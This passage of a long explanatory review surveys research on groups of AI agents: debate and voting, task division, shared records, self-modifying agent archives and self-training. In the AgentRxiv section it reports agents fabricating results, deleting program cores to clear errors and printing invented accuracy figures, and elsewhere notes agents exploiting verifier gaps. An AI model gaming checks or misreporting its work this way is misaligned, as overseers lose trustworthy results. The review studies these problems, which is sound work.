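Mathematicians call a quantity like this, whose expected next value is always its present value, a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler may win or lose a lot, but playing more rounds doesn't make gamblers richer on average. Likewise, one debate may convince the agents of the right answer or a wrong one, but in the model more rounds don't raise the expected share of belief in the right answer. The real agents' average accuracy also stayed roughly flat from round to round.

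Voting amplifies a small advantage. If there are two possible answers and five agents are each right 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time. With 25 agents, this rises to about 85 per cent. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough vote is almost certain to be right whenever the right answer is the most likely one, even if agents give it well under half the time. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding votes makes the group more likely to choose it.

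Debate may also reduce this benefit, because agents that have read one another's answers no longer make independent errors. Five votes after a long debate may be little more reliable than one. That could partly explain why the Qwen agents scored 99 per cent on arithmetic by voting on their first answers but 76 per cent after two rounds of debate. It can't be the whole explanation, because a single agent scored 81 per cent, which is higher than the group's score after debate.

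The proof assumes that an agent's neighbours believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as the agent does. That is reasonable for copies of one model, and Choi and colleagues extend the result to groups of different agents by tracking the belief of the group as a whole. The proof also assumes, more doubtfully, that agents only count answers, so a neighbour with a decisive argument has no more influence than one that guessed. If agents can recognise good arguments, right answers should spread more easily than wrong ones, and debate should help.

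To find out how much debate could gain from preserving right answers, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents that had answered correctly from changing their answers. The Qwen agents' average accuracy rose to between 82 and 84 per cent. Without the key, their best method steered agents towards the previous round's majority answer and brought debate up to about 76 per cent, roughly level with voting.

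Votes are easy to count when questions have definite answers, as these did. Five air-filter proposals would get one vote each, because no two would be identical. Choi and colleagues suggest measuring agreement on open-ended tasks by similarity of meaning, and a program could group the proposals that way and pick one from the largest group. But that would select the most typical proposal, so if the model tends to suggest forty classrooms, the program would pick a proposal with forty classrooms.

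They also tried debate on summarising news articles, taking the best agent's summary in each round. Scored by word overlap with a reference text, the summaries got 26.9, 27.7 and 28.3 over three rounds, compared with 27.6 for the best single agent. The difference is small, but word overlap is a crude measure of a summary's quality and would be nearly useless for judging a research plan.

### Splitting up the work

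Agents in a group can also divide a task between them, which a vote on a single question doesn't allow. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of group: agents that work independently, agents under a coordinator, agents that talk directly to one another, and a mixture. The study covers 260 combinations of model, task and structure, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks that require agents to plan and act. It standardised the tools, instructions and computing, so a group could not win simply by using more computing.

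None of the five arrangements suited every task. Groups did well when their form of coordination matched the structure of the task, and a mismatch made performance worse. More capable models generally scored higher under all five arrangements.

Park and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that groups clearly help when a task divides cleanly into parts that agents can do at the same time. *Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that coordination has made agents worse at reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. The air-filter proposal has parts of both kinds. One agent can look for studies of asthma while another looks for studies of flu. But the number of classrooms depends on the smallest effect worth finding, and the budget depends on the number of classrooms. Splitting these calculations among three agents mostly adds messages, and each message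 may leave out something the next agent needs.

The structure also affects how far an error spreads. If independent agents each write a part of the proposal and a program joins the parts together, a mistake in one part stays there, but no agent will notice it. A coordinator can catch such mistakes, as the main agent did in the CRUX runs, but its own mistakes reach the whole group. This may have happened in Choi and colleagues' centralised debates, where a central agent merged everyone's answers in each round. The Qwen group's arithmetic score fell to 43 per cent after two rounds, about half of what one agent scored alone. Agents that all read one another's work have more chances both to notice an error and to copy it.

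### Teams that can measure their progress

Park and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether communication itself helps. They compared the result from a team of k communicating agents with the best result from k agents working alone. The agents were identical and had no assigned roles. Team members shared a folder with a log of messages, a record of failed approaches and a list of scores. Each team member had to announce an approach that nobody else was trying. It could adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and still had to keep some variation of its own.

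The first tasks were the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finished a game by itself, though Park and colleagues note that newer models succeed easily. Teams of three completed 4.6 per cent of games, compared with 1.4 per cent for the best of three separate agents. Teams of five completed 8.0 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for the best of five separate agents. Matching the team of five would have taken 33 separate agents.

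Nearly all of this gain came from a few games. On one of them, all 64 solo attempts failed, while teams of five succeeded in 65 per cent of their trials. Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain this gap. Even if a lone agent's true success rate were 5 per cent, at least one of five separate tries would succeed only about 23 per cent of the time.

Each agent had the same budget, but the teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents. The teams still did better after correcting for this difference. To match the final results of the teams of three and five, separate agents would have needed 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens as those teams used, respectively. With small budgets, though, the separate agents did better because the teams spent much of their effort on coordination before they had anything useful to share.

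Teams also did better on longer research problems. In one, agents had to write a program that packs irregular shapes into the smallest rectangle. A team of four Claude Opus 4.6 agents scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best solo run and 0.894 for the previous record. In another, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to build the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4 per cent accuracy. The best team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best from an agent working separately and 2,461 for the best known human solution.

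Park and colleagues call these tasks open-ended, and shapes can be packed in many ways. Every attempt still gets an objective score, so an agent can tell whether a teammate's idea is worth adopting. In Choi and colleagues' urn model, such a score gives better answers more weight. Park and colleagues also tested teams of two on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks where the feedback may not reliably rank unfinished solutions. The teams did better than a single attempt but no better than two separate attempts.

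The charity's proposal has no such score. If one agent suggests paying schools to keep better absence records, the others can only judge whether it sounds like a good idea.

### Groups without a fixed target

SwarmWorld, a simulated world by Pal, Wang and Buehler, is closer to an open-ended task in one respect, because the agents decide what to build. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *SwarmWorld* (2026), hundreds of initially identical agents work with a fixed set of actions and materials, and a deterministic simulator evaluates the results. The agents coordinate largely through the objects they leave behind.

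A study discussed in Downes's commentary *SwarmWorld* (2026) compared connected agents with agents working alone. The researchers, quoted by Downes, found that interaction was most valuable for "building and maintaining a technological ecology" and less useful when the aim was only to find one record-setting object. Without instructions, agents also took on different kinds of work, with some exploring and others building or maintaining. They formed lasting neighbourhoods, and a few agents linked several of these together.

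A shared technology plausibly benefits from interaction, since somebody has to repair and reuse what others have made. A record depends only on the best attempt, so anything that makes the agents more alike may do more harm than good (a later section covers this loss of variety). But Park and colleagues' communicating teams did set records. Their rules may explain their success, because each agent had to pursue a distinct approach and could compare measured scores. Removing those rules one at a time would test this explanation.

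If SwarmWorld's finding applied to the charity, a group would be better for maintaining a library of evidence on school health over several years, and separate attempts would be better for producing one exceptional study design. This is a large extrapolation from a simulation in which a program decides whether an object works.

Mimosa, a system by Legrand and colleagues, analyses scientific data. For each task, a model designs a workflow, and a group of agents carries it out by writing and running code. Another model scores the run, and the system uses the score to revise the workflow. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, Mimosa completed 43.1 per cent of the tasks in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 problems from four sciences. It did better than both single agents and groups with a fixed workflow, but working in a group and revising the workflow helped some models much more than others.

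How much of this gain comes from teamwork is unclear, because Mimosa also finds suitable tools for each task and runs them in isolated software environments. An agent may fail at a data analysis only because a library is missing, so a well-prepared environment could raise the score without any help from teammates. Each revision also gives the system another attempt. A lone agent with the same environment and the same number of scored attempts would make a better comparison. ScienceAgentBench tasks have known correct results, so even a clear win there would not show whether a group does better on a proposal or a paper.

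In October 2026, a study of the mouse brain came closer to testing open-ended work. OpenAI announced it jointly with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research in *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*. The study started with an atlas of what happens in brain cells when researchers disrupt particular genes. Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, a newsletter on AI in science, explains that each agent analysed one part of the atlas. The group then linked the results to the scientific literature and suggested explanations for biologists to test.

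EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) describes a group of 1,946 agents that analyzed mouse-brain data in 32 minutes. Experts compared 20 of the group's reports with a single agent's reports on the same material, without knowing which was which. In 60 judgements, they preferred the group's report 45 times and the single agent's 10 times, with 5 ties. They considered novelty, supporting evidence, priority for follow-up and confidence, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

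This is good evidence that biologists preferred the group's reports, but much weaker evidence that teamwork made the difference, because the budgets were probably far from equal. On the largest workload, the group cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. A single agent that kept reading for as long as its budget allowed might have closed much of the gap, or it might have lost track of what it had read. A better comparison would be the same 1,946 agents working without communicating, with a simple program to merge their findings. Since each agent had its own part of the atlas, that version might have done nearly as well.

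The experts' preference also doesn't show that the explanations are true. One report describes a possible link between disrupting the gene Dctn1, cholesterol transport and the death of nerve cells, but this still needs laboratory tests. The often-quoted comparison with months to a year of human work is an estimate based on assumed reading times, not on timing a human team.

### Naam's case against swarms

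The futurist Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large numbers of agents add speed more than intelligence. A thousand agents can work through a thousand problems at once, but he finds that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. He therefore doubts the assumption, made in some forecasts of runaway self-improvement, that billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs. He admits that there is little experimental data and that new evidence could change his conclusion.

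*Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, raises a related problem for such forecasts. Standard models predict how quickly technology will increase the amount of research effort available, but a forecast must also account for how quickly people will learn to use more of that effort at the same time.

The brain atlas fits Naam's view well. Its agents covered a huge amount of material in half an hour, and nothing in the evaluation suggests that they solved a problem too hard for one agent. Debate fits too, since talking did not generally make the agents better at finding the right answer. In the 2026 study *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, groups building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents. Beyond that, both the total and the amount per agent rose.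 This offers Naam's view some support on token use, though using more tokens doesn't mean the software was worse.

Park and colleagues' results are harder to square with the claim that agents mainly add speed. A team of five regularly completed a game that a lone agent had failed 64 times, so the team could do something harder as well as work faster. Among agents working separately, the success rate per agent fell from 0.47 points with three agents to 0.25 with 33, the kind of decline Naam describes, but among communicating teams it was 1.5 points with three agents and 1.6 with five. However, Naam is concerned with thousands or millions of agents, and Park and colleagues warn that returns may diminish beyond five.

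OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, looks like a stronger counterexample. According to the introduction to Naam's essay, many people credit it to a large swarm of agents. But crediting the agents' interaction rather than the amount of computing would require comparing the swarm with the same number of agents working separately. Agents can also check a proof step by step, which makes it more like Park and colleagues' packing problem than the charity's proposal.

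Naam leaves open whether groups can produce conceptual breakthroughs, and *SwarmResearch* (2026) gives some reason to doubt it. In its system, one agent directs many others as they write and test programs. The system found better solutions than rival evolutionary and multi-agent systems, but its developers report that the approaches it explored still tended to be variations on known ones, because organising the agents this way did not make the underlying model more creative.

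## Can a group keep what it learns and do better on the next task?

A group can do better on later tasks by keeping findings, instructions or code from earlier ones, even if the underlying model never changes. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured such gains. In most of them, though, the agents could use a test or a set of known answers to see which changes had worked, and a group writing research proposals has neither.

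A group can keep what it learns without doing better on the next task. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) uses "self-evolution" for revising a scaffold and "self-improvement" only for a gain that a comparison has shown. Under its definition, agents may rewrite their own internal critics but must not be able to change the final scoring.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a condition for keeping a change. If A is the current agent, c is a proposed change to its scaffold, and J is the average reward on the tasks that users will bring, the change is worth keeping only if

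J(A with c) > J(A).

Nobody can observe J directly because the future tasks haven't arrived. So the agents test each change on a validation set and keep the old scaffold unless the evidence for the new one is strong enough.

That can take a lot of evidence. Suppose the charity's group adds its line about sample sizes to the reviewer's instructions, and the line really raises the share of sound proposals from 60 to 70 per cent. The charity would need about 180 proposals written with the line and 180 without it for the expected difference to be twice its standard error, and somebody would have to judge all 360. A group that writes software can run hundreds of tests overnight, which helps explain why most of the evidence comes from tasks with automatic scores.

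### Shared papers and lists of dead ends

The simplest thing a group can keep is a written account of what its agents found. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) gave a group of research agents its own preprint server, a searchable store of papers written by agents. The agents had roles such as PhD student, engineer and professor. For each new paper, they read five earlier papers from the server and five by human researchers, then planned and ran experiments and wrote up the results.

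Its goal was to find better ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test, scored against an answer key. GPT-4o mini solved 70.2 per cent of the problems without help, and the best technique in 40 papers raised this to 78.2 per cent. When the researchers removed the earlier papers and repeated the procedure, progress nearly stopped after about ten papers, at 73.4 to 73.8 per cent.

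Some of the rise to 78.2 may be luck, because the group used the same 500 problems throughout and reported its best result. Sampling error on 500 problems is about two percentage points. If 40 techniques all had a true accuracy of 74 per cent and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 78 per cent on average. Every technique was tested on the same problems, so the errors were not independent and the real effect of luck must be smaller. The run without earlier papers also had many chances at a lucky result and still scored lower, so the papers probably helped.

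Tests that the group had not worked on give better evidence for the technique itself. The technique raised GPT-4o mini's score on medical licensing questions from 74.9 to 81.6 per cent, and on graduate-level science questions from 36.4 to 38.9 per cent. But it has the model reason along several paths and combine the results, which takes more computing than the single answers it was compared with, and a plain majority vote might have gained as much.

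Written findings can also be false. Some of the group's papers reported results that its experiments had not produced. An automatic repair tool sometimes deleted the core of a program to remove an error, and some programs printed realistic accuracy figures instead of measuring them. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the scoring encouraged this, because the group kept the drafts that a language model rated highest, and better results probably earned higher ratings. The researchers checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy. A group working alone would not have had this check, and errors in each false paper could have carried over into the next.

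*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system that keeps a fuller record and uses it to choose experiments. Three analyst agents propose experiments on a shared forum, where other agents criticise them before anyone uses computing time to run them. Six experiment agents run the proposals that survive. All results go into a log that every agent can read, and each team keeps a list of dead ends, noting what it tried, how the score changed and why it gave up. If a gain is small enough to be noise, the agents repeat the experiment with a different random seed. When a team makes no progress for about ten experiments, the agents reopen the discussion and may merge, split or replace their teams.

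On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the group's programs beat an average of 74.4 per cent of human entries on public leaderboards, compared with 66.1 per cent for a single agent called Autoresearch. Most of the scores came from testing against hidden labels, and the rest came from cross-validation. The lead is only suggestive, because results varied widely between tasks and each average has a standard error of six or seven points.

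Another experiment tested how much a list of failures helps by itself. The group and the single agent started from the same program for training a small language model and received the same list of dead ends. The group found seven improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. One of the seven was a recalibration of the starting score, but the other six were real changes to the program. The list did not give the single agent new ideas, and it mostly adjusted settings that were already close to their best values.

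Gao and colleagues gave both systems the same number of experiments, but the group used more tokens. They also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without criticism and comments between agents, the correlation between predicted and measured values on one drug task fell from 0.873 to 0.714, but the score on a task about communication between cells fell only from 0.924 to 0.908. On another drug task, agents that shared nothing scored 0.853, close to the full system's 0.867 and better than any version with only one part missing. Either the results vary a lot from run to run, or agents can do worse with incomplete coordination than with none.

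In these experiments, the group used its record in later attempts at the same problem. Its best product, a method for predicting the effects of protein mutations, also worked on new problems. The group developed the method on one dataset, and the researchers then applied it unchanged to all 217 datasets in a public benchmark. Its average rank correlation with laboratory measurements was 0.700, compared with 0.657 for the previous best method. This is strong evidence that the method is better, but it doesn't show that the agents would do better on their next project.

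### A forum with an exact checker

False findings do less damage when anyone can check them. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a public website where agents work on open mathematical problems. The agents belong to different people and can run on different models. Each problem has a discussion board, a leaderboard and a verifier, a program that scores proposed solutions. Agents can download the verifier and the best solutions so far.

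By May 2026, agents on the site had set records on 11 problems, although several improved the previous best only around the sixth decimal place. The most striking record was on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in eleven, where the best construction had 593 spheres.

One agent posted an arrangement of 594 spheres that overlapped very slightly. Another agent started from that arrangement, replaced the site's score with a smoother function that was easier to optimise, and reduced the error from about 10^-10 to 10^-50. It found that many of the quantities describing the arrangement were almost whole numbers, and rounding them to whole numbers gave a valid solution. The researchers later had agents extend this approach to 604 spheres.

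The second agent didn't have to trust the first, because the verifier could measure how good the arrangement was. But agents that optimise hard against a score will find gaps in the verifier, and the original version had one. It used ordinary computer arithmetic, which was not precise enough to tell a valid arrangement from one with a tiny overlap, so the researchers raised its precision to 80 digits.

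The history of the 594-sphere solution makes it very likely that sharing helped in that case. It can't show how much sharing helps in general, because Bianchi and colleagues had no comparison group of agents working separately with the same amount of computing. It is also hard to know how much human guidance the agents had, because their owners don't have to identify themselves.

The charity could give its agents a forum and a list of past failures, but not this kind of verifier. If one agent posted that schools rarely drop out of air-filter studies, the others might repeat the claim in every later proposal.

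### Lessons carried from one filing to the next

A group can condense its experience into a page of advice instead of storing everything it has found. *FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of this. Its agents review and revise the documents that companies file before selling shares to the public. In the United States, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) read these documents and write to the company about anything missing or unclear.

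The researchers rebuilt 380 such reviews from public records of 96 companies. In each one, a Reviewer agent looks for problems without seeing the SEC's letter. A Filer agent, acting as the company's lawyer, answers the comments, asks for missing facts and edits the document. The agents may repeat this up to three times. The final score is the share of the SEC's 6,099 requirements that the agents noticed and satisfied.

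Two versions of the group worked through the same cases in the same order, using the same model, tools and starting instructions. Both could review and revise their work within a case, but only one carried lessons forward. After each batch of up to 16 cases, the researchers locked both versions' scores. A language model then read the feedback on the learning version's cases and rewrote its advice to the Reviewer and the Filer. The new advice applied only to later cases, and neither version could retry an old one. Since both versions could revise their work, any difference between them should come from the lessons or from chance.

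The version with fixed advice met 24.3 per cent of the requirements, and the learning version met 28.0 per cent. The agents completely resolved 20.8 per cent of SEC comments with learning, up from 16.9 per cent without it. Learning raised the total cost by 5.8 per cent but lowered the cost of each requirement met from $1.61 to $1.48. Harmful edits, such as unsupported claims, appeared in 4.5 per cent of audited cases with learning and 5.8 per cent without.

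Most of the gain came from better repairs. The Reviewer found problems covering 36.9 per cent of the requirements with learning, up only slightly from 35.4 per cent without it. But the Filer satisfied 75.8 per cent of the requirements the Reviewer had found, up from 68.5 per cent. At the end, 88 per cent of the learning version's unmet requirements belonged to problems it had never found.

A lesson from an earlier, smaller run suggests why. The agents had corrected a statement in one part of a filing but left the old version elsewhere, so the new advice told the Filer to search the whole edited document for remaining contradictions. In a later case about a different company, the Filer found and fixed conflicting statements about an accounting choice. A general habit of checking is easy to put into words, but an agent can do little with advice like "notice what is missing".

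Before adopting a new page of advice, the system only checked its format and rejected it if it copied company names or long passages from the reference material. It did not test whether the advice helped, so some lessons may have been useless or harmful but outweighed by better ones.

The requirements came from human regulators, but a language model decided whether the agents had met them. The same model ran the agents and wrote the lessons, so the lessons may partly have taught the agents what that model accepts. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often the grader agreed with people. The result is encouraging, but they ran the cases in only one order. Earlier reviews of a company could inform later reviews of the same company, so a different order could change the size of the gain considerably.

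The charity could copy this design if it had funders' written comments on a few hundred old proposals. If it had only its own reviewer's comments, the writer would learn to satisfy that reviewer.

### Searching an archive of agents

An agent that can program can also change its own tools and control code. The best-known system that does this is the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from FilingLoop's) describes and extends. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program from 2003 that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

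It starts with an archive containing one agent and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be chosen, and agents that already have many working children are less likely.
2. Let the parent edit a copy of its own code, guided by records of its past failures. It might add a tool for editing files or a step that checks its work.
3. Test the child on a few tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
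4. Add the child to the archive if it works, even if it scores lower than its parent.

To avoid getting stuck, the search can favour a weaker agent that has fewer children. In a simplified version of the first step, an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 60 per cent of tasks and has three children gets a weight of 0.15, while one that solves 40 per cent and has no children gets 0.40. If these are the only two agents, the search picks the weaker one about 73 per cent of the time. The weaker agent may contain an idea that becomes useful only after another change.

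On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, this search raised the share of tasks solved from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The score came from software tests, and most of the tasks were not used in the search.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each child learns only from its own line of ancestors. If one branch discovers a better search tool and another discovers a better way of editing, there may never be an agent with both. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets branches share what they learn. The system picks two parents at a time and shows both the pair's combined record of code changes, failed tasks and test results. Each parent then edits its own code. The agents still solve tasks separately and cooperate only on improving the group's members.

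The choice of parents rewards being different as well as being good:

score = performance × √novelty.

Novelty measures how much an agent's set of solved tasks differs from those of the four agents most like it. An agent with a performance of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.36 scores 0.30, so it ranks above an agent with a performance of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.16, which scores 0.24.

Weng and colleagues compared this system with an archive search that kept its branches separate, and let both create the same number of agents. Sharing raised the best agent's success rate from 56.7 to 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and from 68.3 to 88.3 per cent on Polyglot. The scores again came from software tests. With sharing, the best agent on SWE-bench Verified drew on 17 ancestors and had eight of the nine tools that the researchers identified as most useful. Without sharing,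 the best agent drew on 9 ancestors and had five of those tools.

With sharing, the success rate on software repairs rose from 20.0 to 71.0 per cent, but the researchers switched to a stronger language model partway through, so changes to the scaffold don't account for the whole rise. The method without sharing got the same switch, which makes the comparison between the two methods more informative than the improvement over time. The final scores on software repairs also included tasks that had helped to select the agents, although the larger Polyglot test was separate. When Weng and colleagues put other models into the finished scaffold, all of them did better than in the original one, so the benefit did not depend on one model.

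CORAL (2026) is also built around sharing. Bianchi and colleagues describe it as copies of one model using a common memory that lasts for a single run, so its agents are less varied than those on EinsteinArena and stop sharing sooner.

### Making the improver editable

A second limitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine is that a fixed, hand-written procedure examines each agent's failures and generates instructions for what to change. An agent that gets better at programming will carry out those instructions more skilfully, and in this sense it also gets better at improving itself. This does not hold for tasks outside programming, because an agent could become excellent at grading essays without getting any better at editing code.

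Zhang and colleagues therefore put the improver inside the program the agent may edit. A hyperagent consists of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The archive search is unchanged. The agents can't change how it chooses parents or scores children, so the system is recursive only within limits people have set.

On programming tasks, hyperagents did about as well as the original system. The researchers also tested them on paper review and robot control. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper, and the prediction is checked against the real decision. In robot control, the agent writes a reward function, the formula used to score a simulated four-legged robot's behavior during training, and a simulator measures the result. The search used a walking task, but the final test required a new reward function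 that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers froze the improver in one version and removed the archive in another, so that each new agent simply replaced its predecessor. They ran each version five times. These are the median test scores:

| Version | Paper review | Robot control |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Improver frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
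| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Both the editable improver and the archive made a significant difference. Hyperagents outperformed the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, but not by a statistically significant margin, so it is fair to conclude only that they did as well without human customisation.

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the progress. Even guessing should get many yes-or-no decisions right, but the starting agent scored zero because it didn't answer in the required format. Learning the format accounts for a large part of the rise to 0.710. A better comparison is an existing hand-built reviewer from the AI Scientist project, which scored 0.630. The goal was also narrow, since the agent had to match a conference's decisions but did not have to write a review that would help improve a paper.

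Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the improver itself had become better. Their measure, improvement@k, starts with a task agent and a meta agent and keeps the meta agent fixed. The meta agent produces up to k new task agents, and the researchers pick the one with the best validation score. Then

improvement@k = test score of the chosen agent − test score of the starting agent.

Meta agents that had developed on paper review and robot control were given 50 attempts at a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems that human experts had already graded. Their median improvement was 0.630, compared with 0.0 for both the original meta agent and agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine.

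The transferred programs included both a task agent and a meta agent, so the researchers also transferred them separately. The improvement was 0.620 with only the meta agent and 0.100 with only the task agent. This is good evidence that the useful part was a better way of improving agents, rather than knowledge left over from reviewing papers. Several meta agents had added a record of scores over time and a memory for conclusions. One entry was a note that a recent change had gone too far and made the agent accept 94 per cent of papers, and a later entry contained a plan to correct this.

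The starting grader scored zero because of its output format, so some of the 0.630 came from fixing that. The advantage also faded when the original hyperagent had more time and could edit its own improver. After 200 attempts, it scored 0.610 and hyperagents that started with transferred code scored 0.640, a difference that was not significant. Experience from other tasks seems to have sped up the search without clearly raising the final score.

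When the agents began with a good existing grader instead of a broken one, the gain was much smaller, with the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark rising from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent. This smaller gain is probably a better guide to what such a search can add for a group that already works reasonably well.

All of these archives depend on an external score, but the charity's group would have only its own reviewer's marks to guide the search. A later section covers systems in which the reviewers also evolve.

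### Do agents use what the group has kept?

A useful lesson has no effect if the next agent ignores it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested separately how well models write updates and how well they benefit from them. One model attempted a series of tasks while another read the records and updated its scaffold, mainly by writing short procedural guides called skills. The researchers scored each task before its lessons could enter the scaffold. The agents worked alone, on three benchmarks with automatic scoring.

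Which model wrote the updates made little difference. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst of the seven models differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, did slightly better than the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on one benchmark. In one case, the two models wrote guides with the same sequence of steps, and an agent that had failed a task completed it with either guide.

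The model that used the updates mattered much more. The first two columns of figures below are for SWE-bench Verified. The last two are from SkillsBench, a benchmark of varied practical tasks, and show how often each model opened at least one guide and how often it followed the guides it opened.

| Model doing the tasks | Success without updates | Largest gain, in points | Opened a guide | Followed it |
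|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 96% | 76% |

The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, had the most to learn but often failed to open the guides or follow them. It also followed them less closely as it worked. Another language model scored how closely the agents followed a guide, with 1 as the maximum. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.52 just after it opened the guide to 0.13 by the end, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

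Lin and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gained little on software repairs because they could already do most of the tasks. This fits the results on SkillsBench, where Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 5.8 per cent and gained 15.1 points. But strong models can also gain little on tasks they mostly fail. Claude Opus 4.6 started at only 25.6 per cent on SkillsBench and gained 5.8 points. The reported gains may also be slightly overstated, since each is the largest of three gains from different writers. A gain of two or three points chosen this way could be partly luck.

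These results are evidence against the idea that a group will keep improving simply because it keeps storing more lessons. They also suggest that the charity should check how its agents use a lesson before asking for a better one. The reviewer may never open the file about sample sizes, or may read it at the start and forget the advice by the time it gets to the budget. Rewriting the advice would fix neither problem, but the charity could spot the first one immediately in the agents' logs.

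## Can a model train itself on the work of teams of its own copies?

A model can learn from records of its own copies working as a team. In the most direct experiment so far, from October 2026, a model went through this training twice and then did better on research tasks it had not trained on, according to two outside models. Much of the gain seems to come from better working habits, such as dividing up a job and finishing it. There is little evidence that its individual papers are better.

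Written lessons don't help if an agent never opens the file, and training avoids that problem. But a bad lesson is harder to undo after training, because nobody can remove it from the model's weights the way the charity can delete a misguided line about sample sizes from a file.

### Training on questions with short answers

The earlier experiments relied mainly on questions with checkable answers. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) made several copies of one model and trained each separately. Some copies wrote first answers to mathematics problems, and others acted as critics in a debate that ended with a majority vote. The researchers treated the winning answer as correct without looking at an answer key. Each writer then trained on its own first answers that matched the vote. Each critic trained on debates in which it finished with the winning answer, including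 some in which it had started with a different one.

Before any training, the small model Phi-3 solved 45.6 per cent of the held-out competition problems by itself and 53.4 per cent through debate. One round of training raised the debate score to 58.8 per cent, and five rounds raised it to 66.0 per cent. When the researchers instead trained a single model on the group's answers, accuracy peaked after the first round and then fell. They think the model's answers became too similar, and they measured a sharp loss of variety.

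Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, also had the model set its own questions. One model acted as proposer, solver and judge, and it learned by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely in future. The proposer's reward for a question was

(quality + difficulty + format) / 3,

where difficulty is one minus the solver's average score. If the solver averaged 0.3 on a question, the question earned 0.7 for difficulty. That alone would reward impossible questions, so the judge also scored each question's quality and kept poor ones out of the training pool. The judge's own reward depended only on writing its score in the right format. Nothing directly rewarded it for judging correctly.

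The model, Qwen2.5-3B, is also small. Its average score on 22 benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 58.5 when it started with 16 questions of its own, and to 59.9 when it could also use 967 real questions without their answers. But the benchmarks had known answers, and the method was fragile outside such questions. Chen and colleagues report that poor settings could lead the proposer to ask only for open-ended writing, and the model then got worse on most benchmarks.

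Some newer systems still use correct answers to choose their training examples. *DynaFlow* (2026), for instance, trains a coordinating agent on a teacher model's transcripts, keeping only those that end in the right answer. A group of agents that writes research papers can't filter its transcripts this way, because a paper has no single right answer to check against.

### The two loops of MASS

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MASS, a method from UC Berkeley and Sakana AI that uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, as worker, reviewer and designer of workflows. The researchers gave it 12 synthetic research tasks, four each in finance, pharmacy and robotics. Each task required working code, measured results and a research report.

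The inner loop looks for a good workflow for each task:

1. The designer writes a workflow that lists each agent's role, its instructions, what it must hand back, and the order in which the coordinator calls the agents.
2. A team of copies carries out the task.
3. The reviewer compares the result with the best one so far and explains its verdict. If the new result wins, its workflow becomes the best so far.
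4. The designer reads the verdicts and revises the workflow.

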